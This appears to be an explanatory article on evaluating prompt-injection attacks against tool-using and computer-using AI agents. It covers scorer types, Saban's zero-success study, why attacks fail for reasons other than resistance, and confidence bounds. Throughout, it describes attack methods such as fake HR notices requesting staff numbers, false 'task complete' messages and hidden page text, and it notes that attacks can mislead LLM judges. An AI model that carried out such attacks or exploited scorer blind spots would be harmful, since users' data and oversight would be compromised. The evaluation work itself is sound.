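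The mix of cases matters as well as their number. The original AgentDojo had 629 security cases, including 240 in its office suite, which covers email, calendars and files. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, with 560 in the office suite and still 389 across the other three suites. An agent that resisted every office attack but fell for 10% of the others would have an overall ASR of 6.2% on the original version and 4.1% on version 1.2.1.

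### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest way to detect a successful attack is with a canary, a unique marker whose appearance in the agent's actions shows that it obeyed the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses this method and counts an attack as successful if the attacker's target text appears in the details of any action the agent takes. That text never appeared in runs without an attack, so the agent was not producing it by chance.

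A canary check can miss an agent that obeys in different words. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact matching can overlook leaked information that the agent has paraphrased or reformatted. The check can also raise a false alarm if the agent correctly reports the false notice to the IT department but quotes it in full, because the canary would then appear in the agent's email. Runs without an attack would not expose this fault, because they contain no notice to quote.

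A check of the final state, like the rules in WASP, tests for the damage itself, however the agent caused it. But it covers only the kinds of damage its author anticipated, and it can miss a data leak that changes nothing on the computer.

Fixed rules can also be too broad. Agent Security Bench, another test of tool-using agents, counts every call to one of its "attack tools" as a success, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that several of those tools do nothing harmful. Their filter, which removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, cut the ASR for GPT-4o to zero on AgentDojo but only to 16.3% on Agent Security Bench. They attribute the remaining successes to the scoring rule. That explanation is plausible, but it also makes their filter look better.

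The third option is to have a language model judge the record of the run. A judge can recognise a paraphrased leak or an unexpected route to the same harm, so Wang and colleagues use one when no fixed rule will do. Cui and colleagues' judge, GPT-5, agreed with human reviewers on 290 of 300 runs. Most of the disagreements were over whether the agent had refused or partly complied, which is also where the two methods in the DeepSeek study disagreed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided judges because, like Liao and colleagues, they worried that an attack could mislead the judge as well as the agent, in which case the judge would be most likely to miss the strongest attacks.

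### Correcting for missed successes

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how scoring errors change an ASR. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the scorer catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that researchers should expect to observe is then

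$$\text{observed ASR} = s\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, a scorer that catches 80% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures would give an observed success rate of about 2.8%. Roughly seven in ten flagged runs would be false alarms, so every flagged run is worth checking by hand.

When the scorer has flagged nothing, the worry is the successes it may have missed. The term $f(1-\alpha)$ can't be negative, so the observed rate is always at least $s\alpha$. Dividing both sides by $s$ gives

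$$\alpha \le \frac{\text{observed ASR}}{s}$$

The same division applies to an upper confidence bound, the highest true rate that the data leave plausible at a stated confidence level. Suppose a test with no recorded successes puts the upper bound at 2.6%. That is a bound on successes the scorer would have caught. If it catches 80% of them, the bound on all successes is

$$\frac{2.6\%}{0.8} = 3.25\%$$

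or about 3.3%. A correction of that size hardly matters, but some scorers do much worse. In the browser tests by Setia and colleagues, a judge that read only the agent's record caught 5 of 22 harms. With that scorer, $s$ would be about 0.23 and the bound would rise from 2.6% to about 11%.

The hard part is finding $s$. Researchers can estimate it by running positive controls, in which they know the attack worked, and measuring the share that the scorer flags. An estimate from 22 cases is rough, so a cautious team would use a value from the low end of the plausible range. The controls also have to resemble the successes that the test might miss. A scorer could catch every submitted staff number and still miss every number sent by chat. In that case, $s$ would be zero for chat leaks, and a clean result would put no limit on how often they happen.

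### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues developed their formula as part of a broader argument that published ASRs often don't justify the comparisons people make with them. They studied jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to comply with a harmful request, but the argument also applies to prompt injection. An ASR is an estimate of an underlying probability. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR measures its probability accurately. The researchers call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

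Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the older method had a single try. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show that the new method is better. They liken it to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

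Scoring errors can make a comparison misleading even when both rates are defined the same way. In an example Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, attacks succeed against two models half the time, and a judge correctly scores 80% of each model's outputs. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model.

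Measurement can also fail when the supposedly harmful cases are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test for banned political activity, and judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Wang and colleagues address the equivalent problem in prompt injection by asking what the owner of the text has the authority to decide. A job applicant's résumé may state the applicant's qualifications, so an agent that believes them has not fallen for an attack, but an agent that hires the applicant because the résumé tells it to has. On the staff website, a request from the HR department for a staff number would be ordinary business, and a benchmark that counted compliance as a successful attack would overstate the risk.

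Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts these criticisms but rejects the conclusion some people draw from them, that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur argues that a benchmark can support a specific claim, and that researchers can calculate in advance how strongly. For example, a clean result on 520 roughly independent prompts is fairly strong evidence against a harmful behavior that would occur in 1% of trials, but almost no evidence against one that would occur in one trial in 100,000. Kaur also agrees that a high attack success rate is a poor sign of a good test, because attacks that work 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models don't help distinguish them.

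The two positions are compatible, because Chouldechova and colleagues mostly address how to compare rates, while Kaur addresses what one result can establish. Kaur also takes the scoring rule as given in the calculations. A stricter rule counts more events as harmful, so it changes the rate that the test is meant to bound. By Kaur's reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's zero on WASP can support a limit on how often that agent completes such attacks, but not a claim that the agent ignores them, since they diverted it in 45 of 84 cases.

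## How did one study arrive at zero successes in 140 episodes?

Saban wanted to know whether published attacks on computer-using agents still work on newer models. Earlier studies had reported attack success rates (ASRs) of 42% to 98%, but four of the six he examined had tested models that are no longer available and had not released the exact text of their attacks. So he wrote his own attacks based on the studies' descriptions and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None succeeded in 140 multi-step episodes, which came from four phases of his 793-episode study.

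### The sites, tasks and attacks

The study uses eight mock websites: the HR site with the leave form, and sites for project management, customer support, banking, shopping, email, forum discussions and account settings. Saban wrote 24 multi-step tasks for them, such as submitting a leave request, and 6 single-step tasks in which the agent only has to read something. An agent gets credit for a multi-step task only if it carries out every required action, so it can't pass by declaring that it has finished.

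He also wrote 56 attack templates in eight families, with aims such as stealing data, triggering an unauthorized action or making the agent stop working. They range from simple hidden text to false updates about the task, and all are static.

Every model worked under the same conditions, with a screenshot and a text description of the page and 10 to 15 steps. Each attack had a canary, such as a fake staff number or web address. The harness looked for the canary in the text the agent typed and the addresses it opened, and also checked for partial matches and unauthorized changes. Saban then read every episode the harness had marked as a successful attack, but only 10% of those it had marked as resisted, so the results for the rest rely on the automatic check alone.

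### Results by phase

The attacks became stronger and the models newer as the study went on.

| Phase | Models | What it tested | Episodes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | Single-step tasks | 564 | 6.2% and 6.9% |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | Multi-step tasks | 31 | 0% (0/25) and 17% (1/6) |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Four levels of safety instruction | 24 | 0% |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | The most sophisticated attacks | 16 | 0% |
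| 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | One attack from each family | 54 | 0% without the bank task |
| 7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Changes to existing parts of the page | 40 | 0% |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Four levels of safety instruction | 24 | 0% |
| 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Versions of published attacks | 40 | 0% |

Phase 5 was an internal run that Saban did not report separately.

The total of 793 episodes makes the evidence for the zero result look larger than it is. That result comes from 140 episodes, about 18% of the total, while 564 (71%) were single-step tasks on older models.

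On single-step tasks, attacks on the older models succeeded in 17 of 276 episodes against Claude Sonnet 4 and 19 of 276 against GPT-4o. Saban attributes almost all of these successes to one family of attack, in which a false message that the work is already done makes the agent stop early. That family succeeded 36.7% of the time against each model. The one successful attack on GPT-4o in Phase 2 was of the same kind, but it is weak evidence about security because GPT-4o could not complete any of the multi-step tasks even without an attack.

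### Where the 140 comes from

The headline figure covers only Phases 6 to 9, which tested the two newer models:

$$54 + 40 + 24 + 40 = 158$$

In Phase 6, each model attempted three tasks. It did each task once with no attack and once with an attack from each of the eight families, for a total of 27 episodes. One task asked for a bank balance, and Saban dropped it because its expected answer had gone out of date. This removed 9 episodes per model, including the only success recorded against each, and left

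$$158 - 18 = 140$$

The other two Phase 6 tasks still include one episode per model with no attack. Four of the 140 episodes therefore could not have produced a successful attack, leaving 136 that could. The appendix lists no other unattacked episodes in these phases.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 6, without the bank task | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Phase 7 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
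| Phase 8 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Phase 9 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **All episodes** | **82** | **58** | **140** |
| Episodes with no attack | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Attacked episodes** | **80** | **56** | **136** |

Saban follows a different rule in Phase 1, where each model ran 282 episodes but he divides by the 276 that had an attack. The same rule would make the headline result 0/136 instead of 0/140, which raises the upper confidence bound only from 2.6% to about 2.7%.

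Pooling the two models makes more difference. Only 56 of the 140 attacked episodes used GPT-5.4, so an employee whose agent runs on that model has only those 56 as evidence. Saban's table comparing browser and coding results lists 0/140 beside each model, with a note that this is the combined total. A reader who missed the note would overestimate the number of attacked episodes for GPT-5.4 by a factor of two and a half.

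The episodes also cover only part of the benchmark, which has 24 tasks and 56 templates. With the bank task removed, Phases 6 and 9 use just three tasks: requesting leave, adding an item to a shopping cart and replying to an email. These phases supply 72 of the 136 attacked episodes, and half of those 72 involve the leave request.

"Multi-step" here describes the user's task, and some of the tasks may have been quite short. Saban's appendix lists a minimum of two to four actions for tasks on the shopping, forum and settings sites. The figure provides very little evidence about attacks split across several steps. Phase 6 used one attack from the "multi-step" family on each task, or only 4 of its 32 remaining attacked episodes.

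### The system-prompt comparison

Developers can try to protect an agent by putting warnings in its standing instructions, or system prompt. In Phases 3 and 8, Saban tested whether the agents' resistance depended on such warnings. He used four prompts:

- a bare prompt with no safety guidance
- a prompt that told the agent to follow any instructions or notices on the page
- a standard prompt with safety warnings
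- a strict prompt that described all page content as untrusted

No attack succeeded with any of the four prompts, and the agents completed every task. The second prompt's result is the most striking because the developer was in effect telling the agent to obey the attacker.

The comparison is small, however, with 24 episodes in each phase, or six per prompt if Saban divided them evenly. If the true attack success rate against an agent with the bare prompt were 10%, six independent episodes would still show no successes about 53% of the time. Phase 3 tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Phase 8 tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, so there is no comparison for GPT-5.4.

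The zeros may also hide some variation. With the prompt that encouraged obedience, Claude Sonnet 4 copied the format requested by a false HR notice into the form, but typed placeholder letters instead of the staff number. Saban recorded this separately as partial compliance because no real data leaked, but it would still count towards an attempt rate.

Saban also replaced an earlier run of Phase 8 that had recorded one successful attack, with the bare prompt and a false message that the task was complete. He fixed a bug in how the harness handled key presses and ran the phase again, and this time the agent resisted. He attributes the earlier success to randomness in the model's output. Rerunning a faulty test is reasonable, but if randomness was the cause, the attack's true success rate is above zero.

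### Does the resistance come from the model or the provider?

The comparison indicates that the two Claude models did not need a developer's warnings to resist these attacks. Saban goes further and concludes that the resistance lies in the model's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. But the comparison doesn't rule out protection added by the company that runs the model, because changing the developer's prompt may not remove it.

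Anthropic describes one such protection in its documentation. When a developer uses Anthropic's computer use tool, separate programs called classifiers scan screenshots and other results for possible prompt injections. If they find one, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. This protection is on by default, and a developer has to contact Anthropic to turn it off. Anthropic also adds its own system prompt to any request that includes the tool, so even a model given a "bare" prompt would receive other standing instructions.

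If these protections were active during Phase 8, they would have applied at all four levels and could have produced the zero at each. Saban does not say whether his harness used Anthropic's tool or supplied its own controls. The documentation describes the current service, which may differ from the one he used in early 2026.

Filtering can greatly reduce the attack-success rate. When Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker, the rate was 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and 1.9% with improved safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 8.0% to 1.4%. But most attacks failed even without the safeguards, so training alone could plausibly stop Saban's simpler static attacks. We can't tell from his results whether training or filtering was responsible.

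The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, the model can work through OpenAI's built-in tool or a developer's own browser controls. The protections may depend on which one the developer chooses. For example, OpenAI's sample code for the built-in tool stops if a safety check comes up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says OpenAI now supplies a policy in the system message on when the model should ask the user for confirmation, including when developers use the model through its programming interface. A test that removed only the developer's warnings could leave that policy in place.

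A better test would run the same attacks with the provider's filters on and off. If the success rate stayed at zero with the filters off, that would be much stronger evidence that the model itself resists the attacks. But if both rates were zero, the test would not show how much the filters help, so it should also include some attacks strong enough to succeed occasionally.

### Three explanations for the zero

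Saban considers three reasons why every attack failed. One is that the agents never received some of the planted text. The harness cut off the page's text description after 4,000 characters, which could have removed attacks near the end. In Phase 7, he therefore changed existing parts of the page, such as headings and form labels, and still saw no successes in 40 episodes. He concludes that this rules out missing text as an explanation, but it only shows that missing text can't account for all the failures. Some attacks in the other phases may still have fallen beyond the cut-off, and the screenshot would not have shown those in hidden text.

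Another possibility is that the agents focus so closely on the user's task that they ignore anything unrelated. This fits some of what Saban saw, such as agents typing over the wrong text that an attack had put in a form field. An agent like this might be safe without recognising an attack. If so, attacks that look like part of the task should work better, but the few that Phase 9 included also failed.

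Saban favors the explanation that his wording was too familiar. AI companies train models to reject known attacks, and he thinks his hand-written text resembles the examples used in that training. He contrasts it with attacks other researchers produced through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which text works. Those attacks often read strangely and have had much higher success rates.

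The *System Card* offers some indirect support. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of known attacks delivered through connectors, which link it to services such as email, and 97.8% of those delivered through function calls. But OpenAI warns that both tests use part of the data prepared for training, so they don't measure how well the model handles new attacks. A model could therefore score this well and still do much worse on unfamiliar attacks. These tests did not involve browsing, though, and they don't show that Saban's attacks resembled the training data.

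Saban's own results provide little direct evidence for the explanation. The Phase 9 attacks avoided the official-sounding commands that he considers most recognisable, and none of them worked. A small automated search for more effective wording also failed in all 100 episodes. Saban replies that polite or persuasive wording is now familiar to the models too, and that a larger search might succeed. Both points are reasonable, but they make the explanation hard to test, because any hand-written attack that fails can be called familiar afterwards.

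### Saban's warning about the result

Saban tells readers not to cite the benchmark as evidence that these agents are safe in deployment. He describes it as a baseline for static, hand-written attacks, and expects attackers who use reinforcement learning to do far better. He also found that the same two models often failed when he attacked them through coding tools instead of web pages.

Elsewhere he claims more than this warning allows, writing that a model that resists all eight families has at least closed off the failures people could discover at the time of testing. But one person wrote these attacks, and he ran most combinations of task and attack only once. Other people's static attacks have done better against a model from the same generation, with RedTeamCUA's reaching a 50% success rate against Claude 4.6 Opus on high-risk tasks.

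## Can an attack fail without the agent resisting it?

Suppose an agent handles the leave request 200 times with the false notice on the page and never submits the staff number. It may have recognised the notice as an attack. But the agent may never have received that part of the page, it may have been too clumsy to fill in the comments field, or the site may have rejected the entry. An attack succeeds only if the agent sees the planted text, starts to obey it and finishes the attacker's goal, so the attack success rate (ASR) is a product of three probabilities:

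$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{sees}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{sees}) \times P(\text{finishes} \mid \text{obeys})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If the agent sees the notice in 80% of runs, obeys it in half of those, and completes the attack in a tenth of the runs where it obeys, the ASR is 4%. Only the second factor, how often the agent obeys, measures its resistance, but a zero in any of the three makes the ASR zero.

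### The agent never saw the attack

Testers can check for this by saving exactly what the harness sent to the model at each step and searching it for the planted text. Saving only the web page is not enough, because the harness may cut off part of it, as Saban's did after 4,000 characters.

Even if the attack text arrives, the agent may have no reason to read it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in WASP. In one of WASP's tasks, the user asks the agent to post a fixed comment on a GitLab issue. The attack is in the issue's description, which the agent doesn't need to read to post the comment.

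WASP's original attacks no longer succeed against recent models, so Nikolić and colleagues made the attacks less conspicuous and changed the task to make the correct comment depend on the description. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the new attacks had an ASR of 17% (±8 points), and the agent completed every user task when there was no attack. We can't tell from this result how often the original attacks failed because the agent hadn't read them, since the researchers changed the task and the attacks together and tuned some attacks against this model. But testing with only the original attacks would have made the agent seem safer than it was.

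Keeping the attack away from the agent can also be a deliberate defense. Nikolić and colleagues' method replaces comments, reviews and other untrusted content with labelled placeholders. If the agent needs information from one, a second model reads the content and returns only a restricted answer, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. The ASR with this defense was 0%. It rose to 6% when the researchers mislabelled one part of the page as trusted, which exposed the agent to the attack. The 0% therefore applies to the agent with correctly labelled pages, and does not measure how well the model resists malicious text it can see.

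### The agent could not do the task

Benign utility, the share of tasks an agent completes when it is not under attack, shows whether the agent was capable enough for an attack test to be informative. In Saban's multi-step tasks, GPT-4o's benign utility was zero because it kept clicking the same spot on the screen and never typed or changed tabs. The attack was recorded as successful in one of six attacked episodes, but given this failure, that result does not show that the attack worked, nor do the other five show that GPT-4o resisted it.

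The same problem affects one of the newer models. In Phase 9, Saban's last set of hand-written attacks, each model faced ten attacks on the leave request and ten on an email reply. Both models completed the leave request every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8 of the 10 email replies, but GPT-5.4 completed none because it ran out of steps. Counting only the episodes in which the agent finished the user's task gives

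$$(10 + 8) + (10 + 0) = 28$$

instead of 40. No attack succeeded in either count, but all of GPT-5.4's remaining evidence from this phase comes from a single task. Saban's headline figure of 140 still includes the 12 dropped episodes. Without them, GPT-5.4's total of 56 attacked episodes would fall to 46.

Saban also ran the Phase 9 attacks on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The ASR was again zero, but the agent completed the user's task in only one of 20 episodes. The ASR alone would have made Haiku 4.5 look as safe as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

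A capability-conditioned rate covers only tasks the agent can do. It can mislead if testers choose episodes based on whether the agent finished the task while under attack, as in Saban's count of 28. Suppose a false message makes an agent abandon the leave request in 20 of 100 runs, and the agent finishes the other 80 normally. The conditioned rate would exclude all 20 successful attacks and come out as 0/80. Testers can avoid this by using separate runs without an attack to decide which tasks to keep.

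Dropping episodes also discards some evidence. An agent that runs out of steps while writing an email may still have read the planted text and had time to obey it. It makes sense to report both rates and the attempt rate, which doesn't require the agent to finish anything.

### The agent could not do what the attacker wanted

An agent may be good at the user's task but unable to carry out the attacker's. Testers can check this by giving it the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If it fails even then, a planted instruction was very unlikely to succeed.

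Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, used this check to investigate a suspicious zero. They ran AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged three runs. With no defense, attacks succeeded in 19.0% of cases in the banking tasks and 58.3% in the tasks using Slack, a workplace chat service. In the workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files, the rate was 0.0%, which a fault in the test could have caused.

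In a representative task, the user asked how many appointments they had on a certain day and for a summary of each. In the log, the agent opened the calendar and received an event with the attack in its description, so the attack had reached the model. The agent then answered the question and did nothing else. When the researchers directly asked the agent to carry out the attacker's 6 goals, it could achieve 3, so at least some attacks could have succeeded.

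The other three goals still weaken the result. Narisetty and colleagues paired each goal with eight user tasks, for 48 scenarios, but the agent was capable of the attacker's goal in only 24 of them, so the zero attack-success rate is evidence about only those 24.

The researchers think the agent ignored the attacks because the workspace tasks only asked it to read and summarise. In the banking and Slack tasks, it was already sending money or posting messages, so an extra action was less of a departure from the task. This is plausible, and Liao and colleagues also found that no attacks succeeded on RedTeamCUA when users only asked for information. But the three groups of tasks also differ in their tools and attacker goals. A better test would give the agent workspace tasks that require it to send or change something.

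An agent can also ignore an attack without recognising it. Cui and colleagues distinguish agents that identify a planted alert as suspicious from agents that carry on without mentioning it. Their scoring counts both as safe, but they warn that the second behaviour may reflect attention to the task rather than a general ability to detect attacks. Someone who only wants a calendar summary is equally safe with either agent, but an agent that is safe only because its task is limited to reading may become vulnerable when the same person asks it to reply to an invitation.

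### The environment or harness stopped the attack

Some attacks fail because the test environment makes the attacker's goal impossible. Saban's separate set of 50 episodes used web pages from VPI-Bench, an existing benchmark of attacks that appear on screen. With each of the two newer models, the agent started to pursue the attacker's goal in three of 25 episodes. Most of these attempts led to a real Google Drive or Gmail page, where the agent could not log in and so could not finish sending the data.

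Neither model typed a password or other secret in any of the 50 episodes. A test that counted only stolen data would therefore have shown an attack-success rate of zero, even though both models had set out to deliver the data. The login page protected the data here, but Saban notes that a real attacker might set things up differently.

Testers can rule out impossible goals as a reason for failed attacks by confirming in advance that every goal is possible. Evtimov and colleagues confirmed this by hand for all 21 attacker goals in WASP. They criticise InjecAgent for including goals, such as causing physical harm, that an agent could not carry out in that benchmark even if it obeyed the attacker.

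The harness can also end a run too early. *Heads of Security* (2026), a study of defenses against prompt injection, limits each run to 12,288 tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. A run that exceeds the limit counts as a failure for both the user's task and the attack. The study excludes tasks that could exceed the limit without a defense, but an agent that takes on the attacker's goal as well as the user's may still need more tokens than usual. Comparing how many runs hit the limit with and without an attack would show whether this affects the results.

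### The agent stopped working

Evtimov and colleagues measure utility under attack because an agent could achieve perfect security by ignoring the user and stopping at once.

A related failure occurred with OpenAI's o1. In one version of the test software, the model did not write its actions in the required format, so the software could not carry them out. The model performed badly even without an attack, and the researchers left that version out of their analysis. If they had included it, the agent's inability to act could have been mistaken for security.

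Testers need to compare utility under attack with benign utility on the same tasks, because an agent that does badly under attack may do just as badly without one. If the agent submits 95% of leave requests normally but only 40% when the false notice is present, the notice is disrupting its work even if no staff number leaks.

### "Security by incompetence"

Evtimov and colleagues use the phrase "security by incompetence" for agents that obey an attack in WASP but lack the skill to finish it. They warn that attacks may become more effective as agents improve.

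Their comparison of o1 and GPT-4o seems to support this. When the agents were given text descriptions of the pages and GPT-4o had no added warning, attacks diverted GPT-4o in 27 of 84 cases, and it completed the attacker's goal in one. They diverted o1 in 72 cases, and it completed the attacker's goal in 14. The completion rate among diverted cases rose from about 4% to 19%. But o1 completed only slightly more of the ordinary tasks on these sites (21% versus 19%), and the two models used different control software, so general skill may not explain the difference.

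Cui and colleagues' results from nine models also suggest that an agent can have a low attack-success rate (ASR) because it is less capable. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had the lowest ASR in four of their five settings, and the lowest success rate on ordinary tasks in four of the five. On desktop tasks its ASR was 14.4%, but its semantic compromise rate, which includes agents that accept the attacker's goal but miss the button, was 40.7%. Its ASR rose to 35.9% with a new prompt that told it not to give pop-ups special priority, which should have made it safer. Missed clicks can't fully explain its low ASR, however, because its semantic compromise rate was also the lowest of the nine models on desktop tasks.

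Attack success does not rise steadily in later models. In one phase of Saban's study, GPT-5.4 completed all the ordinary tasks, unlike GPT-4o, yet its ASR was still zero excluding the bank task. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks succeeded on 13% of tasks for GPT-5 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1, and averaged 25% across six models. Saban also cites Anthropic's browser test, in which the rate fell from 49.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

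RedTeamCUA shows both effects. In its full-length runs, the attack success rate was 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, higher for Claude 4.5 Opus, and 50% again for Claude 4.6 Opus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got lost before it reached the attack, whereas attacks on Claude 4.6 Opus failed only when it recognised them.

Greater skill raises an agent's ASR if the agent tries to follow planted instructions just as often. Several newer models seem to try less often, by enough to outweigh their added skill, at least for the attacks in these tests. But if an agent's ASR is low because it is clumsy, an update that makes it better at using websites could also make it better at carrying out attackers' instructions.

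A test can avoid crediting an agent for clumsiness by counting every diversion as a successful attack, even if the agent never finishes the attacker's goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies this rule to WASP, and its defended agent, PRUDENTIA, still has an ASR of zero, so inability to finish the attacker's goal can't explain that result.

### What a positive control proves

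Saban uses his single-step results as a positive control to check that the harness can detect a successful attack. The harness recorded 17 successes against Claude Sonnet 4 and 19 against GPT-4o, so it does not mark every episode as resisted.

It shows much less about the 140 later episodes. Almost all of the recorded successes came from messages that made the agent stop early, and detecting that an agent stopped is different from detecting that it typed a staff number into a form. The tasks and models also differed. Saban's final results contain no undisputed success on a multi-step task by any model.

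The harness can detect at least some failures by the newer models. In his other results, it recorded one success against each model on the bank task that he later excluded, and it flagged attempts by both on the VPI-Bench pages. This evidence is limited, though, because the bank successes were again cases of stopping early, and the VPI-Bench episodes used different pages and a broader rule for what to flag.

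A control is more convincing when it has more in common with the test that produced the zero:

| Zero result | Control | Same model? | Same tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4 with untrusted content hidden | The same attacks with the content visible, 17% | Yes | Yes |
| Narisetty and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B on workspace tasks | Banking and Slack tasks, 19.0% and 58.3% | Yes | No |
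| Saban: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on multi-step tasks | Older models on single-step tasks, 6.2% and 6.9% | No | No |

Nikolić and colleagues changed only the defense, so they can credit it with reducing the rate from 17% to zero. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defense that checks an agent's actions against a set of permissions. On the workspace tasks, the ASR was zero both with and without Progent, so that result doesn't show whether Progent works.

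Saban had planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earlier researchers had attacked successfully, but Anthropic withdrew it before he could. A team can still run useful controls without an old model. On the staff website, it could ask the agent directly to enter the staff number in the comments field and submit the form. This would confirm that the agent can do it, the site accepts the entry and the scorer detects it. To check that the notice reaches the model, the team could then replace the model with a simple program that submits the number whenever the notice appears in its input. If both controls work and the real agent still never submits the number, the agent may be resisting the notice or ignoring it, or the notice may be too weak to fool any capable agent. To rule out a weak notice, the team would need to show that it works against another agent that can do the same task.

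## How high could the true rate be after zero successes?

An agent that attackers can defeat one time in a hundred will often pass a short test without a failure. Saban recorded no successful attacks in 140 multi-step episodes. That result would be unsurprising if the true attack success rate (ASR) were 0.1%, not very surprising at 1%, and almost impossible at 10%. The upper confidence bound is the highest true rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result.

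### Deriving the bound

Suppose every attack in a test has the same probability $p$ of success, and no result affects another. One attack fails with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ attacks fail with probability

$$P(\text{no successes}) = (1-p)^n$$

If the true rate were 1%, 140 attacks would all fail about 24% of the time. If it were 5%, they would all fail less than 0.1% of the time. Zero successes in 140 attacks is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 5% but only weak evidence against 1%.

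By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean result just 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 140 trials, the bound is 2.12%. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $np$ is close to $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996. The bound is therefore roughly $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three.

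James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. A new dye causes none in its first 167 patients, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old dye.

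Saban's bound of 2.60% is higher than 2.12% because he used the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which works from exact probabilities like those above. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$. After zero successes, the lower limit is zero, which can't be too high, so the "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Both figures are correct, but a team should say which one it is reporting.

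| Clean trials | Why this number | One-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Saban's Phase 9, only episodes where the agent finished the user's task | 10.15% | 10.71% | 12.34% |
| 40 | All of Phase 9 | 7.22% | 7.50% | 8.81% |
| 140 | Saban's headline result | 2.12% | 2.14% | 2.60% |
| 299 | Smallest test that can put the one-sided bound below 1% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.23% |
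| 2,995 | Smallest test that can put it below 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Taken separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 80 attacked episodes give a one-sided bound of 3.7%, and GPT-5.4's 56 give 5.2%.

### Why the textbook formula fails

Many people would calculate the margin of error with the formula from an introductory statistics course, known as the Wald interval:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

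Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate. When it is zero, the expression under the square root is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether there were 3 trials or 3,000. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that this happens in practice on a benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools.

The formula is also unreliable when there are a few successes. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the interval contains the true rate when that rate is 0.5%. With 591 trials it does so 94.5% of the time, close to the intended 95%. With 592 trials the figure drops to 79.2%. The extra trial makes the interval for a single success slightly narrower, so it no longer reaches 0.5% and misses the true rate in the roughly 15% of tests that have exactly one success.

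Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval includes every true rate for which the observed result would fall within the usual margin of error. After zero successes, its upper end simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} \approx \frac{3.84}{n+3.84}$$

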